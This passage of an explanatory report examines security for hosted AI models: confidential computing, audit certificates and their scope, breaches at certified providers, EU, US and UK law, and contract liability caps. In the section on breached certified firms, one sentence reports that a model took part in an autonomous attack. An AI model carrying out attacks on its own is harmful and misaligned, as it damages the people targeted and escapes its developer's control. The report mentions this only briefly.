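Steps 3 and 4 are called attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes separate checks for the processor and the GPU. Both have to pass, because otherwise the host could pair a genuine confidential virtual machine with an ordinary GPU and read the data there.

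The hospital no longer has to trust the host's operating system, the software that divides the server, or administrators who work through them. It also gets some protection from other customers on the server, because an intruder who escapes from a container and takes over the server would find the hospital's memory encrypted.

The slowdown from this protection is now fairly small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without protection on one server with eight GPUs. Protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when they answered requests, and slowed training by 10–13%. Poor configuration could increase the slowdown in answering requests to 30–40%. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, though they note that NVIDIA reports a similar result. They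 didn't test whether the protection keeps intruders out, or measure traffic between servers.

### What the tenant still has to trust

According to *CloakLM* (2026), the GPU controls who may read its memory, but the model's weights sit there unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid describe data as encrypted even in the GPU's memory, but the four encrypted boundaries they measured are all connections to or between GPUs, so *CloakLM* is probably right. The weights are therefore protected only if the GPU's access controls work correctly.

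Physical access is another weakness. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result while the key stays the same. An attacker can use these repetitions to extract secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing this requires changes to the processor.

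*TEE Anchor* also points out that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre gives good protection. But the host runs the data centre and decides who may enter. Confidential computing therefore reduces the hospital's need to trust the host's software and remote administrators much more than its need to trust the building and the people who work there.

The host can also switch the server off at any time. Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe, so a flaw in the hospital's own program could still leak letters. A thief with a valid key to the application would still get answers.

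Demand for confidential computing is strong among AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all promoted it for protecting advanced models. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked it fourth in importance among types of security work for *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026). But Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chip makers have no common standard for attestation, and companies need ways to investigate an incident when they can't look inside the protected machine.

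### What hosts should do

Hosts need to install security fixes quickly. Only a handful of the tested providers automatically tracked new security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. A host that patches once a month leaves a newly published flaw open for about 15 days on average, while the testers needed only an afternoon to turn known weaknesses into a working attack. SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that lets tenants check the software versions on a rented machine, but it can't show them the host's internal systems.

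Hosts can join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which tells members about flaws before the public learns of them. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, calls private lists a waste of time for flaws that AI finds, because other people with the same models will find them too. His argument has some force, but Nanos and colleagues still recommend joining. Early notice helps if NVIDIA learns of a flaw before attackers do and the host is ready to act on it.

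Layered isolation limits the damage from flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A host should put containers inside virtual machines and give each tenant a separate network, so that one mistake is not enough to expose another tenant. NVIDIA requires strict separation of computing, networks and storage, along with a SOC 2 report, a type of outside audit.

If a barrier fails, the host should tell the tenants whose data was exposed, even if only a friendly tester saw it. The tenants may have reasons to worry that the host doesn't know about. An intelligence agency, for example, might consider the names of its projects secret.

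Finally, hosts should reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft and Google pay bug bounties that can exceed $100,000. Among GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues knew of a paid programme only at Together, and the others offered at most a contact address. Bounties also need stable rules. They also report that AMD refused a researcher $10,000 for a serious flaw after changing its rules to exclude that type of attack.

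## SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and FedRAMP: what a certificate shows

Few tenants can test a host as SemiAnalysis did, so most rely on audit reports and certificates. Hosts usually list these on a web page called a trust centre. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 from the international standards body ISO, and FedRAMP from the US government.

| Scheme | Who issues it | What the assessor examines | Period | What a customer may read |
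|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An accounting firm | The design of a company's controls | One date | The full report, which isn't public |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accounting firm | The design, and whether the controls worked | Usually 6 to 18 months | The full report, which isn't public |
| ISO 27001 | A certification firm | How the company manages information security | Three years, usually with yearly checks | The certificate |
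| ISO 42001 | A certification firm | How the company manages its work on AI | Similar to ISO 27001 | The certificate |
| FedRAMP | The FedRAMP programme | One cloud service | Ongoing, with yearly assessments for most classes | Basic facts; federal agencies can get the evidence |

### SOC 2: an opinion on the company's own description

According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report has three parts: the company's description of its system, a written statement from its managers that the description is fair and the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion on both, with a list of the tests and their results. Only people who understand the system, including customers and prospective customers, may use the report.

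Suppose a platform promises to remove departing employees' access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the platform's procedure could achieve that. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks when access ended for people who left during the period the report covers.

Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives 6 to 18 months as the typical period that a Type 2 report covers. The travel company ATPI's Type 2 report (2025) covers only 3 months, and the IT services company ANS's (2025) covers 12. A trust centre may show the same "SOC 2 Type 2" badge for either report.

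The company also decides much of what the auditor examines. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* explains that only the security category is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. The auditor tests the controls against commitments the company has made to its customers, so a company that promises less faces a less demanding test. Linford & Co also came across a vendor that had written its own "SOC 2". A real report contains an opinion signed by an accounting firm, and a tenant should look for that page first.

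AWS gives customers its SOC 2 report through an online portal and publishes a shorter SOC 3 report, according to AWS's *SOC*. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) puts 188 services in scope for the twelve months to March 31, 2026. That period includes the seven weeks when organisation-wide bans failed to stop long-term keys on Bedrock's newer endpoint. An auditor who tested such a ban with an ordinary signed request would have missed the gap. A tenant with access to the SOC 2 report can check what the auditor tested and whether the auditor found any exceptions.

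### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001: certificates for a management system

ISO 27001 is a standard for an information security management system, which is a company's process for finding risks, choosing controls and reviewing whether they work. A company can adopt the standard without seeking a certificate (Mirtsch, 2021). If it wants one, a certification firm first examines its documents and risk assessment. The firm then checks the system in practice through interviews, evidence and testing, according to Pacific Cert's *Reduce IT Risks by Implementing ISO/IEC 27001 Security* (2025).

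The assessor looks at how the company manages security and doesn't certify that a particular product is secure. A host could have a sensible process for handling newly published flaws and still be two weeks late with an important fix.

EY CertifyPoint (2024) states on the certificate it issued to Google that, because the assessment uses samples, it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

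ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. Fireworks AI describes it as covering responsible development and deployment, including risk assessment, transparency and bias reduction. An assessor might ask who decides whether a model is fit for hospital use, or how the company checks for unfair results. These questions are useful, but ISO 42001 isn't a security test. A host could answer them well and still run different customers' containers on a shared network.

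In October 2026, the AICPA, the accountants' institute that sets the rules for SOC 2, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. They claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), but it is too new to have a track record.

### FedRAMP and its 20x route

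The US General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) describes FedRAMP as a standard, reusable way to assess the security of cloud services for the federal government. FedRAMP authorization applies to a particular service, so one of a company's products can have it while another doesn't.

In June 2026 FedRAMP changed the name of its approval from "authorization" to "certification", because each agency must also give its own authorisation before it uses a service. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that four classes replaced the three old levels. Class A is for companies working towards a higher class, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) describes Class B as suitable for small-scale, inessential use and Class C for common services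 that a whole agency may depend on.

FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, examines a long list of individual controls, traditionally with an agency as sponsor. The newer route, 20x, requires the company to demonstrate the outcomes stated in Key Security Indicators, partly through automated checks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was open to all providers and that FedRAMP would stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications don't end that day, although Bennet's account suggests they do.

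Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, assessors must determine whether the running service does what the company documented and whether that produces the intended result. FedRAMP tells them that documents can't prove a control exists or works. This assessment is closer to a product test than certification under either ISO standard is.

How much a FedRAMP assessment shows depends on the indicator and the assessor. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the company to keep reviewing whether its security training is effective, which is little evidence of whether one tenant can read another's memory. In a review of its own pilot, FedRAMP (2026) also acknowledged that assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

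An independent assessor must cover every applicable indicator at least once a year for Classes B and C, according to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date this requirement starts.

The full 20x process has just begun. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete it at Class C. OpenAI's ChatGPT and about a dozen other products had Class C certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 products had started the process.

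### Which services the certificates cover

| Platform | Scheme | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | SOC 2 | Bedrock, among 188 AWS services | Twelve months to March 31, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High | Approved Claude models | Undated |
| Google's model platform | FedRAMP High | Claude on the platform | Undated |
| Google | FedRAMP 20x, Class B | Gemini for Government | Since January 21, 2026 |
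| Microsoft Foundry | FedRAMP High | Azure OpenAI | Early 2025 |
| OpenAI | FedRAMP 20x pilot, Class C | ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform | Announced April 27, 2026 |
| Anthropic | FedRAMP High | Claude for Government | Undated |
| Anthropic | FedRAMP 20x | Nothing yet; certification under way | November 3, 2026 |
| Fireworks AI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701 (privacy), ISO 42001 | The company, with exact scope in each document | Undated |

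A company may be covered by a scheme that its row doesn't list. A tenant of Databricks, Hugging Face or CoreWeave can make the same list from the company's trust centre.

The company name on a certificate does not reliably show which of the company's services it covers. EY CertifyPoint's certificate names Google, but Google publishes the copy described above for Firebase, its service for building apps. A tenant of the model platform needs to check that the certificate's scope includes that platform.

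Some exclusions cover only part of a service. AWS's system description includes Amazon Augmented AI, which sends a model's uncertain answers to human reviewers, but excludes the public and vendor workforces that can do the reviewing. The description also includes Amazon Bedrock. A tenant that uses AgentCore's code interpreter should therefore check that AWS includes it, instead of assuming that "Bedrock" covers it.

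FedRAMP approval can also depend on how the tenant buys the model. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists Claude at FedRAMP High through Bedrock, Google's platform and Claude for Government. Anthropic also sells Claude Enterprise on AWS Marketplace, but warns that this product isn't FedRAMP authorised. AWS doesn't necessarily run the software that customers buy through it.

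When Anthropic announced the approval for Bedrock, only two Claude models were available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI (2026) says it is still narrowing the gap between its government and commercial versions, so an agency may not get every feature it saw in a demonstration.

### The controls left to the customer

A SOC 2 report also lists complementary user entity controls, which are things the platform assumes its customers will do. The platform's own controls may depend on these customer actions to meet the platform's commitments, according to Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants. A model host might assume that customers delete the keys of people who leave, give each program only the permissions it needs, and read their logs.

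If the hospital doesn't do these things, the auditor's favourable opinion doesn't help it much. In Case A, an auditor could have tested the platform's checks thousands of times without finding a fault, and the tenant would still have received the bill.

The hospital should copy the list into its own records and give every item an owner. For example, for "customers remove unused credentials", it could name the administrator responsible, set a monthly review and keep the results. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs* warns that a missing customer control can prevent the customer's auditor from relying on the platform's controls.

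### A certified platform on an uncertified host

Tenants also overlook the part about subcontractors. The company under examination can choose the inclusive method, in which its auditor also tests the subcontractor's relevant controls. Or it can choose the carve-out method, in which the report describes what the subcontractor does and which controls it needs, but the auditor doesn't test those controls.

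Suppose the hospital sends its discharge letters to a summarising platform that has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report. The platform rents GPUs from a smaller host that has no certificate, and the platform's report excludes that host's controls.

| What protects the letters | Who operates it | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital's program has the key | Hospital | Nobody, unless the hospital did |
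| The platform's staff can't browse customers' data | Platform | The platform's auditor |
| The platform promptly removes departing employees' access | Platform | The platform's auditor |
| Other customers can't escape from their containers | Host | Nobody |
| The servers' management controllers are out of customers' reach | Host | Nobody |
| The host's staff can't copy data from the servers | Host | Nobody |

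The platform can truthfully advertise its report, and its auditor has done nothing wrong. But the last three rows contain the kinds of weakness SemiAnalysis found, and the hospital has no evidence about any of them. Acadifi, another accounting study site, uses a similar example and concludes that customers may have to evaluate the carved-out host separately.

Modular's *Trust Center* offers a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the company's model-serving platform and names the outside companies that provide its GPUs and cloud infrastructure, so a customer can ask each of them for its own report. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that some GPU sellers at the bottom of an earlier ranking had neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 and relied on underlying providers that also lacked SOC 2.

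The hospital should ask the platform which method its report uses, and request the host's report if the platform's report carves out the host. If the host has no report, the hospital can ask the platform to move its work to a host that has one, or use confidential computing to reduce its dependence on the host's software. If the host's report in turn carves out the company that runs its data centre, the hospital has to request that company's report too.

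### Breached companies that held certificates

Fireworks AI had SOC 2 Type 2 and all three ISO certificates in the table. Its *Fireworks Achieves Triple ISO Certification* was apparently written in 2025, so the company almost certainly held the ISO certificates before the intrusions of October 2026. The company said ISO 27001 covered its controls for access and vendor management. The first intrusion used the company's internal credentials, and the second came through a vendor.

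Neither intrusion proves that the assessors made a mistake. Fireworks may have had reasonable procedures that failed once, or the development machines may have been outside the audited system. Customers can check whether the SOC 2 description includes those machines. But Fireworks had told them that the certificates gave "confidence that their data, models, and workflows are protected". That claims much more than a management-system certificate can support.

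Attackers distributed malicious copies of LiteLLM's software packages, which connect applications to many models. PointGuard AI's *Delve Compliance Failure Enables Malware Supply Chain Exposure* reports that LiteLLM had obtained a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification through Delve, a start-up that automates audit paperwork. PointGuard AI describes Delve as the issuer, but only an accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report.

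In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower writing as DeepDelver accused the company Delve of inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending customers to firms that approved whatever they received. ComplianceHub says the investigation examined about 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found them essentially identical. These remain allegations. A notice in AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* says the institute is looking into anonymous claims about an unnamed compliance vendor.

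If the allegations are true, customers who relied on those reports had no independent evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk. LiteLLM has since obtained new certificates through a different compliance company, Vanta, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The Delve allegations don't explain what happened at Fireworks AI, because it had worked with Vanta and Advantage Partners on its SOC 2.

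A certificate can also be accurate but irrelevant to an incident. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that agencies gained access to GPT-5.6 through a FedRAMP-approved service weeks after one of the models took part in an autonomous attack. The approval covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, but not how a model behaves or, apparently, the systems where OpenAI tests unreleased models.

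### Reasonable assurance, and whether certified firms are safer

Auditors can reply that they never promised to prevent breaches. In a SOC 2 report, they give an opinion on whether controls provided "reasonable assurance" that the company met its commitments. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. The Journal of Accountancy adds that a report gives the customer useful information, but the customer remains responsible for the risk.

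The argument that one breach doesn't discredit a certificate is a fair defence of an auditor who did the work properly. It helps the platforms less, because they use the same reports to persuade customers that their data is safe. By the same reasoning, a year without a breach doesn't validate a certificate. A better test would compare how often certified companies and similar uncertified companies are breached.

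The evidence on that is weak. PECB, which has a commercial interest in certification, pointed out that no company with ISO 27001 was among the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015. It also reported that only about 24,000 companies held the certificate in 2014, so few potential victims were certified in the first place. If a share c of comparable companies is certified and the certificate makes no difference, the chance that none of the n largest breaches hits a certified company is

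(1 − c)ⁿ

With twenty breaches, the chance is 36% for an illustrative 5% share and 82% for a 1% share. PECB's observation is therefore about what one would expect whether the certificate is useless or good.

Pandey's thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to preventing breaches. But a sample of breached companies can't show how often certified companies avoid a breach.

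Investors seem to value the certificates. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have believed that the companies were safer, or that a certificate would help them win contracts.

A convincing study of whether certified companies are safer would have to follow similar companies over several years. It would also have to allow for certified companies detecting and reporting more of their breaches, which could make them look less safe than they are. SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 GPU clouds could avoid that problem because the testers looked for weaknesses themselves. If SemiAnalysis published each provider's results next to the certificates the provider held at the time, tenants could see whether certified providers had separated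 their customers better than uncertified ones.

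## European and American law on the security a host owes

A SOC 2 report is voluntary, but European Union law requires hosts to control access to their systems and report serious breaches. The United States has no equivalent general law, so hosts' duties there come from consumer protection law, state breach laws, sector rules and contracts.

### NIS2: what clouds and data centres must do

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for medium-sized and large companies in important sectors, including cloud computing and data centres. A GPU cloud counts as a cloud provider because it rents out shared computing power on demand. A model API service probably counts too, since the directive treats software sold over a network as cloud computing.

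Each member state writes NIS2 into its own law, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies directly and sets the same detailed requirements for cloud and data centre providers across the EU. Many of these requirements address the kinds of failure described earlier, whether or not EU law covered the company involved.

| What the regulation requires | A failure it addresses |
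|---|---|
| Grant the least access needed, and restrict administrators' privileges as far as possible | Hugging Face's single administrator credential for many clusters |
| Separate production systems from development and testing | The Fireworks development machines that led to customer data |
| Separate the administration network from the operational one | Management controllers that tenants of some GPU clouds could reach |
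| Apply security patches within a reasonable time | A flaw in NVIDIA's container software, still open at several hosts nine months after the fix |
| Respond to alarms promptly | Hugging Face's monitoring, which noticed the attack but didn't escalate it |
| Where appropriate, make suppliers report incidents and allow audits or supply audit reports | An uncertified host behind a certified platform |

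The wording gives hosts a lot of discretion. It doesn't specify how long a "reasonable time" is, and a host may skip a patch if it documents why the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. The regulation requires hosts to separate their own systems from third parties' systems, but it doesn't mention customers who share a server. A regulator who wanted to penalise a host for putting unrelated customers' containers on one machine would have to argue from the general rule.

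The regulation's access control rules may cover more than hosts expect. They define "user" as anyone with access to the company's systems, which, read literally, includes tenants, and they require credentials to change at set intervals. An API key that never expires is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the regulation does not require a host to offer spending caps or network conditions, which would have helped most in Case A.

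### When a host has to report

NIS2 requires companies to report "significant" incidents. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month. Where applicable, the early warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act (directive text on Springlex, 2022).

A host's deadlines start when it becomes aware of a significant incident, not when the first odd log entry appears. The European Commission counts a host as aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that such an incident has occurred. The host must make that assessment promptly, but a slow investigation still postpones every later deadline.

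For a cloud provider, a suspected malicious act that compromises customers' data is significant even if it affects only one customer. If nobody suspects malice, the threshold is 5% of the service's EU users or one million of them, whichever is smaller. A host whose faulty dashboard shows one tenant's data to another may therefore not have to report the exposure if the person who noticed it had no malicious intent.

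A host must also report an incident that could cost it more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a start-up with a turnover of €4 million, the threshold is €200,000. Only the host's own losses count toward this threshold. In Case A, Amazon's systems worked as designed and the tenant received the bill, so AWS would probably not have had to report a similar theft in Europe. The reporting rules therefore largely exclude the most common way to lose money on a hosted model.

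These rules may change. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) marks up the amendments to NIS2 that the Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The package would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data. A company should check the current text before it puts any deadline in its plans.

### DORA: direct supervision for a few hosts

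The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that DORA also covers any outside company that supplies them with computing services, but that EU authorities directly oversee only the "critical" ones.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the list of critical providers under DORA on November 18, 2025. The list names 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and some data-centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any specialist GPU cloud. Morgan Lewis (2025) says some companies left off the list arguably meet the criteria, and points to a global outage on the day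 the list was published as a sign of how many suppliers a service can depend on.

Critical providers face annual risk analyses and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says the EU authorities have about 30 staff for this work, or fewer than two per provider, though national authorities also contribute people. A provider that doesn't cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

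DORA regulates every other host indirectly, through its contracts with banks. The bank remains responsible for its own risks, and DORA requires its contract with the host to include certain terms, such as security standards, help during incidents and, for important functions, a right to inspect. A GPU cloud that wants banks as customers has to accept those terms.

### GDPR: duties that follow personal data

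Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. When the hospital sends discharge letters to a hosted model, it is normally the controller and the host is a processor.

A processor has its own legal duty to keep the data appropriately secure (Article 32). It must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay" (Article 33), and it needs the controller's permission to bring in another processor (Article 28). If that other processor fails, the one that hired it remains fully liable to the controller. The certified platform therefore can't disclaim responsibility to the hospital for its uncertified GPU host, even if the platform's auditor ignores the host.

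Regulators can fine processors as well as controllers. In March 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million under the UK GDPR. Intruders had entered through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication, a control for which the tenant is usually responsible under a shared-responsibility model.

The GDPR protects only personal data. If a thief copies a company's model weights and nothing else, it will usually not apply.

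### Article 55: the developer's duty, carried out by the host

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk.

The developer often doesn't own the infrastructure its model runs on. If the weights are on a rented cluster, the host employs the guards, patches the management controllers and decides who may enter the building. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has no power under Article 55 of the AI Act over a host that isn't also the developer. NIS2 still binds the host but sets no special level of protection for weights.

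The duty binds the host only if the developer writes it into the contract. A useful clause would name the machines that may hold the weights, restrict which of the host's staff can access them, set a deadline for patches, and give the developer a right to test. Such a clause is easier to get for a developer renting ten thousand GPUs than for one selling through a marketplace. On Bedrock, the developer can't access the accounts that hold its model, so it has to rely on AWS's promises and audit reports to meet its own legal duty.

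### One breach at a GPU cloud

Suppose a large GPU cloud in the Netherlands serves a German bank and a developer of a systemic-risk model. An intruder uses a stolen staff credential to copy the bank's customer chats and part of the model's weights. The host becomes reasonably certain of this at 9:00 on Monday and tells both tenants at 9:00 on Tuesday.

| Who must tell | Whom | By when | Maximum fine |
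|---|---|---|---|
| Host | National cybersecurity authority | Tuesday 9:00, then Thursday 9:00, then a final report within a month of the second notice (NIS2) | Host: at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Host | The bank and the developer | Without undue delay (NIS2; also GDPR for the bank's data) | Host: €10 million or 2% under the GDPR |
| Bank | Financial supervisor | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and by Wednesday 9:00 at the latest; then an update within 72 hours and a final report a month later (DORA) | Bank: set by national law |
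| Bank | Data protection authority | Friday 9:00 (GDPR) | Bank: €10 million or 2% |
| Bank | Its affected customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high (GDPR) | Bank: €10 million or 2% |
| Developer | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; by Sunday 9:00 if it follows the Code of Practice (AI Act) | Developer: €15 million or 3% |

Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage, the higher one applies. The first row includes "at least" because member states can set a higher ceiling than NIS2 requires.

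The last row depends on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harm to people, property and infrastructure, and doesn't clearly cover the theft of model weights. The Code clearly covers such theft and allows five days for the first report.

The bank's deadlines run from Tuesday because it found out that day. If the host had waited until Thursday to tell it, the data protection authority might not have heard from the bank until the following Sunday, six days after the host was certain. Fireworks took three days to tell Uber and more than a month to confirm which of Notion's data the intruders had reached. Tenants need notice more urgently than any regulator does because they can cancel the stolen keys, yet the host's deadline for telling them, "without undue delay", is the weakest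 in the table.

### The United States: enforcement after the fact

The United States has no general federal statute on how a host must secure its customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap by enforcing a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if it promises security it doesn't provide, and it may treat them unfairly if weak security causes substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid.

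The FTC's case against GoDaddy, which hosts millions of websites, is the closest precedent for an AI platform. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy advertised its security but failed to keep track of its equipment and software updates, log security events properly, and separate its shared hosting from less secure systems. The FTC's 2025 order requires GoDaddy to run a full security programme and undergo regular outside assessments. The order came years after GoDaddy's breaches and included no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. It can seek penalties if GoDaddy breaks the order.

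If a platform advertises "complete isolation", the FTC can accuse it of deception if the isolation turns out to be incomplete. A host that promises very little is harder to accuse of deception, but the FTC can still call its security unfair.

Every US state has a breach-notification law. Most require the company that owns the data to tell the people affected, and a company that only stores the data to tell the owner. That is why Uber sent the notices about its drivers' licences after the breach at Fireworks. California requires the storing company to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and since January 2026 has given the owner 30 days to tell residents. But these laws cover listed types of personal information, such as licence and social security numbers, and the lists usually don't include model weights or API keys for models.

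Some sectors have stricter rules. A host that stores patient records for an American hospital is a "business associate" under the health privacy law HIPAA, so the law's security requirements apply to it directly. Government customers impose further rules through procurement, including FedRAMP and a defence rule that requires contractors to report incidents within 72 hours. A 2022 statute would extend 72-hour reporting to critical infrastructure more widely, but the duty takes effect only through a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA.

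WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes another growing group of federal requirements for data centres: reviews of foreign investment, Justice Department limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on advanced chips. These rules are meant to keep foreign adversaries out and do little to stop one American tenant from reading another's files. WilmerHale advises data centre developers to allocate many of the other security duties by contract.

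### The UK bill is close to becoming law

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under security rules for the first time. It entered the House of Commons on November 12, 2025 and reached the Lords in June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It was not yet law at the start of December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on December 7.

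The bill covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A server with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, so roughly a hundred of them reach the lower threshold. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, including some that could have caused harm but didn't, to Ofcom, the communications regulator. A GPU cloud that rents space in someone else's building wouldn't be the operator, but British rules already cover many cloud companies, and the bill would strengthen those rules.

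Companies would have to report within 24 hours and again within 72, as under NIS2. Business Quarter explains that customers would be told only after the full report. That order works better for a power failure than for a stolen credential, which thieves may test within seconds.

The UK government was still changing its cyber security bill in the autumn. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) describes a broader test for which incidents companies must report. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an October amendment to help the government learn from AI security incidents. Kiteworks' *UK Cyber Security Bill* gives the maximum fine as £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. After the bill passes, further regulations are needed before these changes bind hosts, and Baker McKenzie (2026) expects the bill to take full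 effect by 2028.

### What a tenant can recover under the contract

Fines go to governments, so a tenant usually has to rely on its contract to recover its losses. AWS's standard customer agreement has long limited each side's liability to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous twelve months. It also excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and for the value of the customer's content. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms have used a similar twelve-month cap.

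If a tenant pays p a month and loses L, the most it can recover under such a cap is

min(L, 12p)

A bank that pays €40,000 a month and loses €5 million could recover at most €480,000, less than a tenth of its loss. The hospital could recover an even smaller share, because summarising letters is cheap. It might pay $1,500 a month and have a cap of $18,000, while a leak of patients' records could cost it millions. The cap depends on how much computing the tenant buys, not on how sensitive its data is.

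The AWS agreement also makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Under that clause, a customer hit by LLMjacking must normally pay the resulting bill.

Large customers can negotiate, and often ask for a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches, a fixed deadline for notice, and a right to see audit reports. A small tenant will probably have to accept the standard terms, and should consider insurance or sending less data. A cap between two companies doesn't bind the people whose data leaked, who can claim compensation from either company under the GDPR.

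### Voluntary standards for model weights

The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to steal them and defines five security levels according to the attacker each should withstand:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
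| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and using confidential computing. In 2024 it judged that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was not yet achievable and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. A shared cluster where any tenant can reach the management network would have difficulty meeting even SL2, the second-lowest level.

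Developers have adopted parts of this in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage severe risks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND security levels for particular capabilities, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how a model would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment. In effect, this also placed a requirement on the host, since Anthropic couldn't document safeguards that the host refused to provide. But the host's customers can't see what the two companies agreed to.

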